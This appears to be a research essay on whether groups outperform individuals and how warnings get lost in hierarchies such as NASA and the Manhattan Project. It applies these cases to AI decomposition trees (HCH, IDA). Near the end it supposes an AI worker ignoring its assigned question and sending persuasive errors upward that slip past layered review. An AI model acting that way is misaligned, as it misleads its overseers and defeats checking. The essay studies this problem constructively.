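Suppose each of four people has a 30 percent chance of solving a puzzle alone. All four fail with probability 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so at least one succeeds 76 percent of the time. A group of four must beat 76 percent to show any gain from working together.

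Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, applied this baseline, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for k people, to an experiment by Marjorie Shaw that social scientists often cited as evidence for the superiority of groups. Shaw gave her students two puzzles about ferrying people across a river and one about moving a stack of discs:

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Baseline for four people | Groups of four that solved it |
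|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 | 46% | 3 of 5 |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Discs | 2 of 21 | 33% | 2 of 5 |

The groups beat the baseline every time. But with only five groups, chance could easily explain the differences on the first and third puzzles, though it is an unlikely explanation for the second.

Lorge and Solomon also showed how a group could beat the baseline just by pooling its members' abilities. Suppose a puzzle has two stages, and that 15 percent of people can do both, 15 percent only the first, 15 percent only the second and 55 percent neither. The baseline for four people is 48 percent. But a group also succeeds if one member can do the first stage and another the second, which raises its chances to 61 percent.

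The gain can be much larger with more stages. If a person has a 5 percent chance of getting through ten equally hard and independent stages, the chance at each stage is 0.05^(1/10), or 74 percent. A group of four almost always includes someone who can do the next stage, so the group finishes 96 percent of the time. If the four worked separately, the chance that at least one of them would finish is 19 percent. Lorge and Solomon considered ten stages unrealistic for Shaw's puzzles, but a long piece of reasoning may well have that many. The calculation is encouraging for factored cognition, as long as the group knows what the stages are and recognizes a correct step when someone proposes it.

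### When people can recognize the answer

Patrick Laughlin and colleagues used a problem whose answer people can easily recognize. Each of ten letters, say A to J, stands for a different digit, and the solvers must find out which. On every trial they propose a sum in letters, receive the result in letters, and then test a guess. If A + B = DG, for example, D must be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. Adding all ten letters gives 45, which reveals the letters for 4 and 5.

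In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. Pairs did no better than two people working separately, according to Scientific American, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) also found that groups of three beat both pairs and the best individuals on puzzles of this kind. However, groups do not usually beat the best individual. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups trying to work out a hidden rule only matched the best individuals.

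Once a member has found the right code, the others can check it against every sum they have tried. If nobody can demonstrate the answer, the group may have to vote. Suppose that each member independently has a 40 percent chance of being right, and that everyone else chooses the same wrong answer:

| Members | Chance of success if one correct member can convince the rest | Chance of success if the majority decides |
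|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 25% |

Extra people help a great deal in the first case but do harm in the second. Real groups often fall somewhere in between, and rank can affect whether they accept a correct answer. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study of American aircrews in which the group rejected a correct answer one time in ten if the pilot had found it, but one time in three if the gunner had.

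In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) had 1,231 participants work alone or in groups of three or six on 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Groups did better than a randomly chosen individual on 19 of the tasks, but better than the best of an equal number of individuals working alone on only five. Whether a task had a demonstrably correct answer best predicted how well groups would do. Groups did well at making words from a set of letters, where anyone can see whether a word is valid, but had no such advantage at writing advertisements, although both tasks call for invention. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so the experiment can't prove that demonstrability caused the advantage, but the result fits Laughlin's.

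### Hidden profiles

In a hidden profile, a group has enough information to find the best option, but each member's share of it points to a worse one. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give the example of three people choosing a sales manager. All three know A's disadvantages and the advantages of B and C, but each of the remaining facts is known to only one of them:

| Candidate | What each member knows | What the three know together |
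|---|---|---|
| A | 1 advantage, 2 disadvantages | 3 advantages, 2 disadvantages |
| B | 2 advantages, 1 disadvantage | 2 advantages, 3 disadvantages |
| C | 2 advantages, 1 disadvantage | 2 advantages, 3 disadvantages |

A is the best candidate, but every member has good reason to prefer B or C. A manager who asked each of them for a recommendation would hire the wrong person. Adding up the members' counts wouldn't help, because the total includes each fact that everyone knows three times. It gives A three advantages and six disadvantages, and B six advantages and three disadvantages. To choose correctly, the manager has to find out which of the members' facts are the same.

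In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose between three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83 percent of the groups chose the best candidate. When Stasser and Titus divided the information among the members in a way that hid the best candidate's strengths, only 18 percent of the groups chose that candidate, even though the members could have pooled what they knew by talking. A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of tasks like this, known as hidden profiles. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the information. Groups that discussed more of their members' private information made better decisions.

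One reason groups fail is that more people can bring up a shared fact than a private one. In a group of three where each member mentions half of what they know, a fact that all three know comes up 88 percent of the time, and a private fact 50 percent. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck add that members tend to negotiate over their initial preferences instead of exchanging information, and that they give less credit to facts they didn't already know or that count against their favourite. Groups whose members disagreed at the start were more likely to find the best candidate, even when no member had initially preferred that candidate. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, therefore argue that groups need more intensive and less biased discussion.

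These experiments are the closest laboratory match to the split context of a decomposition tree. They may overstate the problem, because a tree's users could ask workers to report facts instead of defending a preference. But group members also have an advantage over workers who see only a subquestion, because they all know what the group is trying to decide and can question one another.

### Who can talk to whom

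In 1951, Harold Leavitt tested the effect of limiting communication. He seated five people in separate compartments and gave each a card with five of six possible symbols. Only one symbol appeared on all five cards, and the group had to find it by passing notes. In an arrangement called the wheel, four people could write only to a fifth in the middle, while in the circle, everyone could write to two neighbours.

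The wheel needs only eight notes, four to send the information to the person in the middle and four to send the answer back. Groups in the wheel soon found this method and became faster than groups in the circle, who sent more notes and made more mistakes but enjoyed the work more. The wheel is a decomposition tree with one level, and it suited this task because the person in the middle could easily understand and combine the four reports.

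The result changed in a later version, when experimenters replaced the symbols with mottled marbles that were hard to describe. People in circles gradually agreed on what to call each marble and greatly reduced their mistakes, whereas groups with a central person improved much less. Networks without a centre also tended to do better in studies with harder problems, because the central person in the other networks had too much to deal with, much as the boss of 100 people does in the models of hierarchy.

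More communication is not always better, though. Binghamton University describes a recent experiment in which people who interacted with fewer others felt more isolated but produced better ideas.

### Harder problems and larger teams

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) used a task that they could make harder without changing anything else. Participants assigned students to rooms, trying to give the students the rooms they valued most while obeying rules about who could live near whom. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, while a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers compared 196 groups of three with 234 individuals, and identified the best individuals by their scores on earlier tasks.

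Groups achieved more per minute than even the most efficient individuals on the hardest version of the task, but less on the easiest. At every level of difficulty, groups lost about the same amount of time by continuing to search after finding their best solution and by taking longer to agree that they were finished, but the time they saved in reaching their best solution grew as the task got harder. But their solutions were never better than those of the highest-scoring individuals. Groups explored more widely, but 14 percent of the time they submitted a worse solution than the best one they had found, compared with 6 percent for the highest-scoring individuals.

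Groups' advantage on harder problems does not hold for every task. Hu and colleagues found it again in the room task, but on Whac-a-Mole, a game of quick reactions, groups did worse relative to individuals as difficulty increased.

Few experiments have used larger teams. In 2016 Andrew Mao and colleagues had 47 teams of between one and 32 people map the effects of a disaster from online messages. People in teams made less effort than people working alone and spent more of it on easy subtasks. But they collaborated more as their teams grew, and the largest teams outperformed an equal number of people working separately. The task resembles factored cognition in that many people can sort messages at the same time, but differs in that everyone could see the shared map. *The more the merrier* suggests, however, that a larger group might not be preferable on complex problems whose answers are hard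 to demonstrate.

### Collective intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether the same is true of groups. They gave 40 groups of three a variety of tasks and found that a single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the groups' scores. They called this factor collective intelligence and found it again in a larger study. It was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence, and more strongly related to how evenly they took turns speaking and how well they could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

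Other researchers disputed this. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported that members' intelligence explained most of the differences between groups in their experiments. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and argued that the evidence for a general factor was weak. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others replied in 2021 with data on 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did.

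The average may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *The Insensitive Ruins It All*, the score of a group's least socially sensitive member predicted its collective intelligence and the average score did not, as would be expected if this part of the work were conjunctive. Collective intelligence may also be limited to certain kinds of task. *The Task Space* cites a review of 21 studies that found it only on well-structured tasks, which have a reliable way of reaching the solution and either a verifiable answer or a set of options to choose from.

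Even if the factor is real, it offers little help in a decomposition tree, because workers on separate branches do not talk to each other and so cannot take turns speaking or notice that a colleague is confused.

### Short tasks with strangers

Most of these groups were a few strangers who worked together for an hour or less. The room task, for example, had a ten-minute limit. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck argue that such experiments underestimate groups, because the members have no time to learn from one another and nobody chose them to suit the task. This is less of a problem in a comparison with Ought's workers, who have only 15 minutes.

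The lack of recursion matters more. In nearly all of these experiments, everyone sees the whole question, and nobody delegates part of a subquestion to someone else. Such experiments therefore test whether people can pool ideas or information, but not whether a problem can be split repeatedly until the pieces are small.

Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes a study that tested one way of dividing a question. Some groups watched a video telling them to break an estimate into smaller estimates and calculate the answer from those, while others were told only to share their initial guesses. The groups told to break the estimate down were more accurate by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would put a typical one ahead of about 60 percent of the groups told only to share guesses. People told to use the same method on their own did not benefit in the same way, so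 dividing the question seems to have worked better when people could discuss the division.

### Large and small teams in science

Scientists choose their colleagues and may work with them for years. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, and found that small teams tended to disrupt science and technology with new ideas while large teams tended to develop existing ones. They measured disruption by looking at later citations:

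D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If later researchers cite a paper without citing what came before it, D is close to 1. If they nearly always cite the earlier work too, D can approach −1. The pattern also appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it was not simply that more original scientists prefer to work in small ones.

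But D also depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose a = 40, b = 10 and c = 50, so D = 0.30. If the authors add more references, ten of the 40 papers counted in a might also cite one of the new references, and another 50 papers might cite only the new references. Then a = 30, b = 20 and c = 100, and D falls to 0.07, although the discovery is the same. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued that longer reference lists bias the measure in this way, and their reanalysis found a different relationship with team size. In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out that if a database has no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, so any later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. If such gaps are more common for papers with few authors, small teams will look more disruptive than they are.

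Some version of the result may still hold after these corrections, but it would be indirect evidence about factored cognition. A list of authors shows how many people worked on a paper, but not how they divided the problem or how much of it each had to understand.

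## Secrecy and lost warnings: information that does not reach those who need it

Groups with a hidden profile often choose badly even though nobody is deliberately hiding information. Outside the laboratory, managers sometimes withhold context from workers on purpose, and warnings can weaken as people pass them up a hierarchy. Both problems can arise in a decomposition tree, because each worker sees only what somebody above chose to pass down and sends back only a summary.

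### Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed tens of thousands of people, most of whom did not know what they were making. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes the rules. People could have only the secret information their jobs required. They worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. Managers divided blueprints so that each revealed little about the whole plant, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At one uranium plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation of their work.

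General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called this policy "the very heart of security". He also thought it made people more efficient, because they concentrated on their own jobs instead of satisfying their curiosity. Many scientists disagreed. Leo Szilard told Congress that the project could have had uranium for bombs 18 months earlier if people had combined facts from different compartments, though nobody can test that estimate. Edward Condon left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, after a month. James Franck conceded after the war that the officers had to be strict, but thought the policy had wasted talent and time.

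Los Alamos was a partial exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave people access to documents that would help them work better, and the laboratory held a weekly colloquium on technical problems. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the project. He and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules, which Los Alamos needed to know. His fear of leaks was justified, since two of the laboratory's scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were spying for the Soviet Union.

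Los Alamos was unlike most of the project. Goldberg notes in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that Groves understood the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical components. The project's success is good evidence that people can build and run a plant without knowing its purpose, but much weaker evidence that they could have designed the bomb that way, because the bomb's designers were exempt from this restriction.

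### Feynman's two accounts

The exemption did not cover a group of young men whom the Army had chosen for their engineering ability and put to work on IBM calculating machines. Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that nobody had told them what their numbers meant, and that they had finished three problems in nine months. When Feynman took over the group, he got special permission to give them a lecture on the purpose of the work. They then finished nine problems in three months, nine times the previous rate.

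They also began to improve the method. Each problem was a deck of about 50 punched cards that went through the machines repeatedly. If one card had a wrong number, the error spread in each cycle only to the cards near it. The group realized that instead of starting again, they could recalculate about ten cards around the mistake, which was much faster than running the full deck, and then put the corrected cards back.

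However, several things had changed at once. The previous supervisor had stopped supervising because he was too busy experimenting with the machines. Feynman's group also ran two or three problems at the same time. If that alone doubled or tripled their output, the other changes account for a factor of 3 to 4.5. The lecture gave the men a reason to work hard as well as an understanding of the calculation, so we can't tell from this case how much was due to motivation and how much to information. The account is also one participant's memory, from a talk he gave about thirty years later.

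Before the IBM machines arrived, Feynman and his colleagues tested the procedure with a room of women using desk calculators. Each woman did a single operation, such as cubing a number, and passed the result on. This was much faster than having each person do every step. Feynman does not mention telling the women what the numbers were for. Together, the two episodes suggest that people can carry out a fixed procedure with very little context but need more context to improve it.

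Feynman's other account concerns missing safety information. A plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee was learning to separate the explosive kind of uranium. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited and saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way, and they said they would. The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much at once. But water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so in a solution perhaps a hundredth of that amount could start a deadly reaction.

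Feynman inspected the plant and found the situation was worse than Segrè had thought. For example, Segrè had noticed boxes stored in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that they could not follow a list of rules unless they understood how the physics worked, and the colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The staff then learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the plant.

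Motivation explains little here, because the staff lacked a fact. The officers who decided what the staff needed to know also lacked it, so they could not see that anyone needed it. The same can happen to a worker who writes a subquestion and has to guess which parts of the background matter.

### Intelligence before 11 September 2001

The 9/11 Commission found similar gaps between and within American agencies. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. A month later, agents in Minneapolis who had not seen the memo arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose instructors had become suspicious of him. The CIA had known for more than a year that one of the future hijackers had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not have him put on a watchlist until late August. In its 2004 report, the Commission urged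 the agencies to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share".

Secrecy was only part of the problem. Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, note that an FBI field agent had to choose between solving his own cases and working with others to find broader patterns. The Bureau had long been decentralized, which suited the first task but, they argue, led it to fail at the second. Sharing everything also creates work for the recipients. If each of 50 offices sends ten warnings a week to all the others, every office receives 490, and someone still has to notice which two are related.

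### How the O-ring problem became routine

The Space Shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which NASA assembled from segments. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. On at least 12 of the first 24 flights, the gas eroded a ring or leaked past it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* compares what inspectors found with how NASA's reviews before later launches described it:

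| Flight | What inspectors found | Description in later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (November 1981) | Erosion 0.053 inches deep | Not discussed before the next flight |
| 10 (February 1984) | Erosion 0.040 inches deep | "Acceptable" |
| 12 (August 1984) | Erosion, and the first soot behind a primary ring | "Allowable" |
| 15 (January 1985) | The worst leakage so far, with the rings at 53°F | "Acceptable risk" |
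| 17 (April 1985) | Erosion 0.171 inches deep, and damage to a backup ring | "Closed" |
| 22 (October 1985) | Erosion 0.075 inches deep, and leakage in two other joints | "Within experience base" |
| 23 (November 1985) | Erosion in two joints and leakage in one | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

Details also disappeared between one level of review and the next. After the 15th flight, the booster project's own review on 8 February 1985 had 26 charts on the O-rings. The review at the next level up, four days later, had 18. Both briefings included the conclusion that cold weather made damage more likely. The review after that had one chart, and the top-level review on 21 February had two. Charts do not record everything that speakers said, but managers at the top saw much less of the evidence.

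Yet Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, did brief officials at headquarters on erosion in August 1985, using 55 charts. The briefing was separate from the reviews that decided each launch, and it bypassed Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager. Aldrich later testified that the booster project had not classified erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log of problems that his office had to review.

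### The night before Challenger

The forecast for the launch on 28 January 1986 was 26°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* traces what happened to the engineers' warning:

1. On the evening before, Thiokol's engineers told NASA managers by telephone not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest so far. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, explained that cold rings would seal more slowly, but said he could not quantify the risk.
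2. A senior NASA engineer said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers withdrew to confer, and one asked the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later they told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching.
3. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, spoke to Aldrich later that night about the ships that would recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that matter resolved at his own level.
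4. At five in the morning, Mulloy told the director of his NASA center that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had resolved it.
5. Aldrich, the launch director and the head of space flight at headquarters never heard about Thiokol's objection.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. From the third step onwards, people passed on the decision but little or nothing of the disagreement behind it.

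The engineers' case was also weaker that night than it could have been. Much of the argument concerned two flights with leaking joints, one cold and one warm, which seemed to show that temperature made no difference. The Commission later compared all the flights, counting only O-ring damage in the joints between a booster's segments, not in its nozzle joints. It found damage on only three of 20 flights with O-ring temperatures of 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. The pattern appeared only when the undamaged flights were included, and nobody on the telephone call had that comparison in front of them.

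Feynman, who had lectured the computing group at Los Alamos, was now a member of the Commission. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Rank does not explain all of the differences. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300.

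Officials also took earlier successes as evidence of safety. If the risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row was still 0.99²⁴, or 79 percent. If it was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure, 24 successes were almost certain. The record was therefore less than 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under a risk of 1 in 100. By the end of the program, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or one in about 68.

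### Foam on Columbia

The second loss had a similar history. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*, the shuttle's designers were extremely worried that foam insulation might come off the external fuel tank and hit the orbiter. But shuttles kept returning safely after losing foam, and NASA came to treat the damage mainly as a maintenance problem. The board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that one part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, had lost foam on 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

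On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of foam from that part of the tank struck Columbia's left wing. It was roughly two feet long and moving at more than 400 miles an hour relative to the shuttle, according to NASA (2013). Analysts e-mailed a report and video clips throughout NASA and its contractors the next day, according to Spaceflight Now, but the clips could not show how badly the foam had damaged the wing. NASA staff made three requests for pictures of Columbia in orbit, and the board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* mentions an unanswered e-mail that the engineer Rodney Rocha sent four days into the flight, asking whether the crew had instructions to inspect the wing. The board's chairman, Hal Gehman, testified that bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting another agency's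 offer to take pictures, Furniss reported, though nobody knows whether pictures would have saved the crew.

Meanwhile, Boeing engineers estimated the damage and presented slides to NASA managers. The title of one slide suggested that the test data erred on the side of caution. A line at the bottom gave the volume of the foam ramp as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the pieces in the tests. The ramp was therefore 640 times as large as the test pieces, but a manager who read only the title would have been reassured. Managers decided that the strike did not endanger the flight. Columbia broke up on 1 February while returning to Earth, and its seven astronauts died.

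Slides remained a problem after the inquiry. In *PowerPoint does rocket science and better techniques for technical reports*, Edward Tufte, who studies the presentation of data, examined NASA's slides about foam for a later mission and complained that the main report often left out numbers and units.

### Fear, habit and compression

The simplest explanation for these failures is that people feared the consequences of speaking up or wanted to please someone. The Challenger commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice to accommodate a major customer. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, testified that he was used to proving that the boosters were ready, but that evening he found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and could not.

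Experiments confirm that people are slow to pass on bad news, even to strangers. In 1970 Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found that students with a message for another participant were less likely to pass on its content when the news was bad. In a 1987 experiment by Bond and Anderson, participants gave test-takers their results. Participants took about twice as long to report a failure as a success when the test-taker could see them, but the delay disappeared when the test-taker could not. Nobody's job was at risk in these experiments, so some of the reluctance comes from embarrassment or the wish to appear sympathetic.

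The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in her 1996 book on Challenger, arguing that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules rather than knowingly risked lives. Engineers and managers analysed each case of damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, and the new damage became part of what they expected. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and the Columbia board applied the idea to both accidents. It accounts well for the table of O-ring damage, but pressure from NASA better explains why Thiokol's managers changed their advice within half an hour.

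Warnings can also be lost simply because someone shortens the material. The top-level review covered the whole shuttle, so its members could not have studied 26 charts on every worrying part. Somebody had to cut the material down, and people who already believed that erosion was acceptable had little reason to keep the details. The three explanations are compatible. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed both reliance on past success and organizational barriers that blocked safety information and stifled disagreement.

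Workers with no career at stake would not fear dismissal or the loss of a contract. They would lose just as much information to compression, and probably more if they had only 15 minutes. Normalization would persist wherever they inherited earlier judgments. A newcomer who reads only that damage is "within experience base" cannot tell that the deepest erosion in that experience has grown from 0.053 to 0.171 inches. Seeing the measurements may alarm a newcomer more than someone who has grown used to them. Workers could also still be afraid to report problems if whoever trains or pays them rewards welcome answers.

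### The 737 MAX and the Titan

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down by moving the horizontal part of its tail. Boeing at first limited each movement to 0.6 degrees. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and allowed the software to act at low speeds, but the Federal Aviation Administration officials who decided on pilot training did not know this. They agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

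The officials had relied on a description of MCAS that was once correct and became dangerously wrong when Boeing changed the software. A description can go out of date without any bad motive, but Boeing had a strong incentive to keep pilot training short. In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its pilots had learned of the change and concealed it from the officials. Prosecutors later charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

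Fear was much more prominent in the case of the Titan, a submersible that imploded in June 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic*. The US Coast Guard's report of August 2025 found that its operator, OceanGate, had used firings and threats of firing to discourage people from raising safety concerns. OceanGate had fired its director of marine operations in 2018 after he criticized the vessel. In 2022 people heard a loud bang as the Titan surfaced, and sensors afterwards recorded a change in its hull, but OceanGate kept using the vessel without properly investigating.

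Stockton Rush, the head of the company, was one of the five people who died. He had known about the concerns for years and rejected them, so a better way of passing warnings upwards would not have been enough, and somebody else needed the authority to stop the dives.

### The launches nobody investigated

Apart from the Manhattan Project, all of these cases come from inquiries into disasters. Garicano and Rayo warn that hindsight can make a failure look predictable when it was partly chance, that failed organizations may differ from others in many ways, and that writers may choose cases that suit their argument. They therefore treat failures as parables, not as direct evidence of causes.

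Suppose that engineers object to 50 out of 1,000 launches and managers overrule them every time. Two of those 50 launches end in accidents, as does one of the other 950. The objections are valuable, because the launches that engineers oppose are about 40 times as likely to fail as the others, even though 48 of the 50 go well. Investigators who study only the accidents will find an ignored warning in two cases out of three, and may wrongly conclude that ignoring a warning is usually fatal. They need the records of the successful launches to compare the failure rates, just as the engineers at Thiokol needed data from the undamaged flights.

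Studies that do not start from disasters provide better evidence. The hospital handover study counted errors across thousands of admissions, most of which involved no harm. In aviation, NASA runs a confidential system through which pilots and others report mistakes and near misses, including on flights that landed safely. Because the reports do not go directly to the regulator, people have less to fear from making them. But people choose what to report, so the system can reveal a hazard without showing how common it is.

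## How far the comparison with AI decomposition trees holds

Most of the people who handled the O-ring warnings meant well, but the warnings never reached the officials who had final authority. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that decomposition trees would fail for similar reasons. He called his post an uncharitable rant that conveyed his intuitions rather than his considered opinions, and he agreed with a commenter that such rants are one-sided. His argument is still worth examining step by step because other researchers dispute different parts of it.

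### Wentworth's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Organizations do badly at dividing cognitive problems that nobody has divided before, although most of their members are trying to help.
2. The main cause is that good interfaces are scarce and information travels poorly between people. Bad motives matter less.
3. The workers in a decomposition tree would imitate people, so the same cause would operate there.

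Wentworth accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. But a decomposition tree has to keep dividing its subproblems, and a single essential subproblem that nobody can divide may make the whole tree fail.

He supported the first premise with his own years in technology companies and Ought's relay experiment. In late 2018, 103 programmers took ten-minute turns on 40 mathematical programming puzzles. They solved only four in 48 hours of work, although one player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Ought drew no firm conclusion, because the players were inexperienced, 15 of the puzzles got five turns or fewer, and nobody ran a rigorous comparison with people working alone.

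The result also does little to decide between Wentworth and his critics. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is more optimistic about decomposition trees, predicted before anyone played that one of the puzzles would take more than 50 times as long in relay. He would have expected much better results from 30-minute turns.

Wentworth defended the second premise in an earlier essay, *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, where he uses "interface" for anything that translates between two ways of structuring a problem. One example is an old refrigerator with controls marked "freezer" and "refrigerator". The owner wants to set the two temperatures separately, but the machine has a single thermostat, and each control changes both compartments. In another example, a designer asked an engineer to put something at the top of a web page without moving anything else. Both were competent and wanted the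 same page, but they argued for about half an hour before it emerged that the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down.

The essay's evidence of scarcity is the money people pay lawyers, accountants and programmers to translate what they want into terms a complicated system accepts. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a lawyer also sells knowledge of the law and a licence to practise it. The essay's point about expertise is stronger. Someone who doesn't know a field often can't tell good work in it from bad, so hiring more experts doesn't remove the difficulty.

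### Do shared aims solve the problem?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, objected to the second premise. In economists' models of why large firms exist, or why monopolies do harm, most of the inefficiency disappears without the assumption that people have conflicting interests. Everyone in a real company has some reason to claim credit and shift blame, but copies of one person would have much less reason to do so.

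Wentworth replied that prices carry information even when everyone shares a goal, as they would for two hospital departments sharing a machine. Another commenter described a group of housemates who spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating what each of them could safely do. They then agreed on a charge for each small unit of infection risk, which people calculated for themselves and paid to the house. This greatly reduced the negotiations, even though the housemates had trusted each other all along. Wentworth added that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people where nobody was gaming the system.

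These cases show that shared aims are not enough, but they don't show how much of the trouble in a large organization comes from conflicting aims. Wei Dai also made the good reply that if the remaining difficulty is the amount of labour needed to work out other people's costs, an idealized tree has unlimited labour for that.

Shah attacked the third premise. He thought trees would differ from bureaucracies in three ways:

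- The workers are identical and pursue only the assigned task.
- Designers can work out an elaborate protocol once and use it for every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee.
- Trees can be far larger. After 100 rounds of training in which each worker may ask two subquestions, the system approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰.

Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but said if so much depended on them, researchers should already be testing such protocols on people. He rejected the point about scale, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if a larger group of these workers does at least slightly better than a smaller one. He expected it would, partly because he thought small human teams usually beat individuals.

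### Can a tree check its way out?

Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, questioned the conclusion more than the premises. He argued that a tree could spend over 99 percent of its effort on checking. The person at the top could pass the whole question unchanged to many teams that try different approaches and criticize one another, much like a scientific community. Bad interfaces would then waste effort but would not make the tree's answer wrong.

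Wentworth had two replies. The first is that persuasive errors are more likely than ordinary ones to survive checking. A worker deep in the tree might ignore the assigned question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is compelling, each worker above passes it on, though nobody intends harm.

Suppose that a tree produces a million answers at the bottom, of which 10,000 contain ordinary errors and 1,000 contain persuasive ones. Each answer goes through three reviews. A reviewer lets through half of the ordinary errors and 90 percent of the persuasive ones:

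| | Before review | After three reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 10,000 | 1,250 |
| Persuasive errors | 1,000 | 729 |
| Persuasive share of all errors | 9% | 37% |

Review removes more than four-fifths of the errors here, so it is well worth doing. But the remaining errors are harder to spot, and more rounds of the same kind of review would make hard-to-spot errors an even larger share of those left. The danger is greatest if workers choose the answer that sounds most convincing and have no experiment or proof to test it against.

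Wentworth's second reply is that nobody can delegate the top question. If that question doesn't express what the asker wants, every worker below may answer correctly and still solve the wrong problem. The asker could have the workers list questions she forgot to ask, but she cannot tell whether the list is complete unless she already knows what should be on it.

Collman thought a carefully chosen team at the top could manage this by asking about possible misunderstandings at every step. Neither side had evidence about such a team. Collman conceded that his case was harder to make for systems that developers could train in practice, because such elaborate checking would take too many resources. His argument is therefore a better defense of HCH than of Iterated Distillation and Amplification.

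### Six differences and which way they cut

The difference in aims favours decomposition trees by an uncertain amount. Copies of a model have no departments to protect. But if they imitate people closely, they will also imitate habits that don't depend on self-interest, such as leaving out evidence against their own answers.

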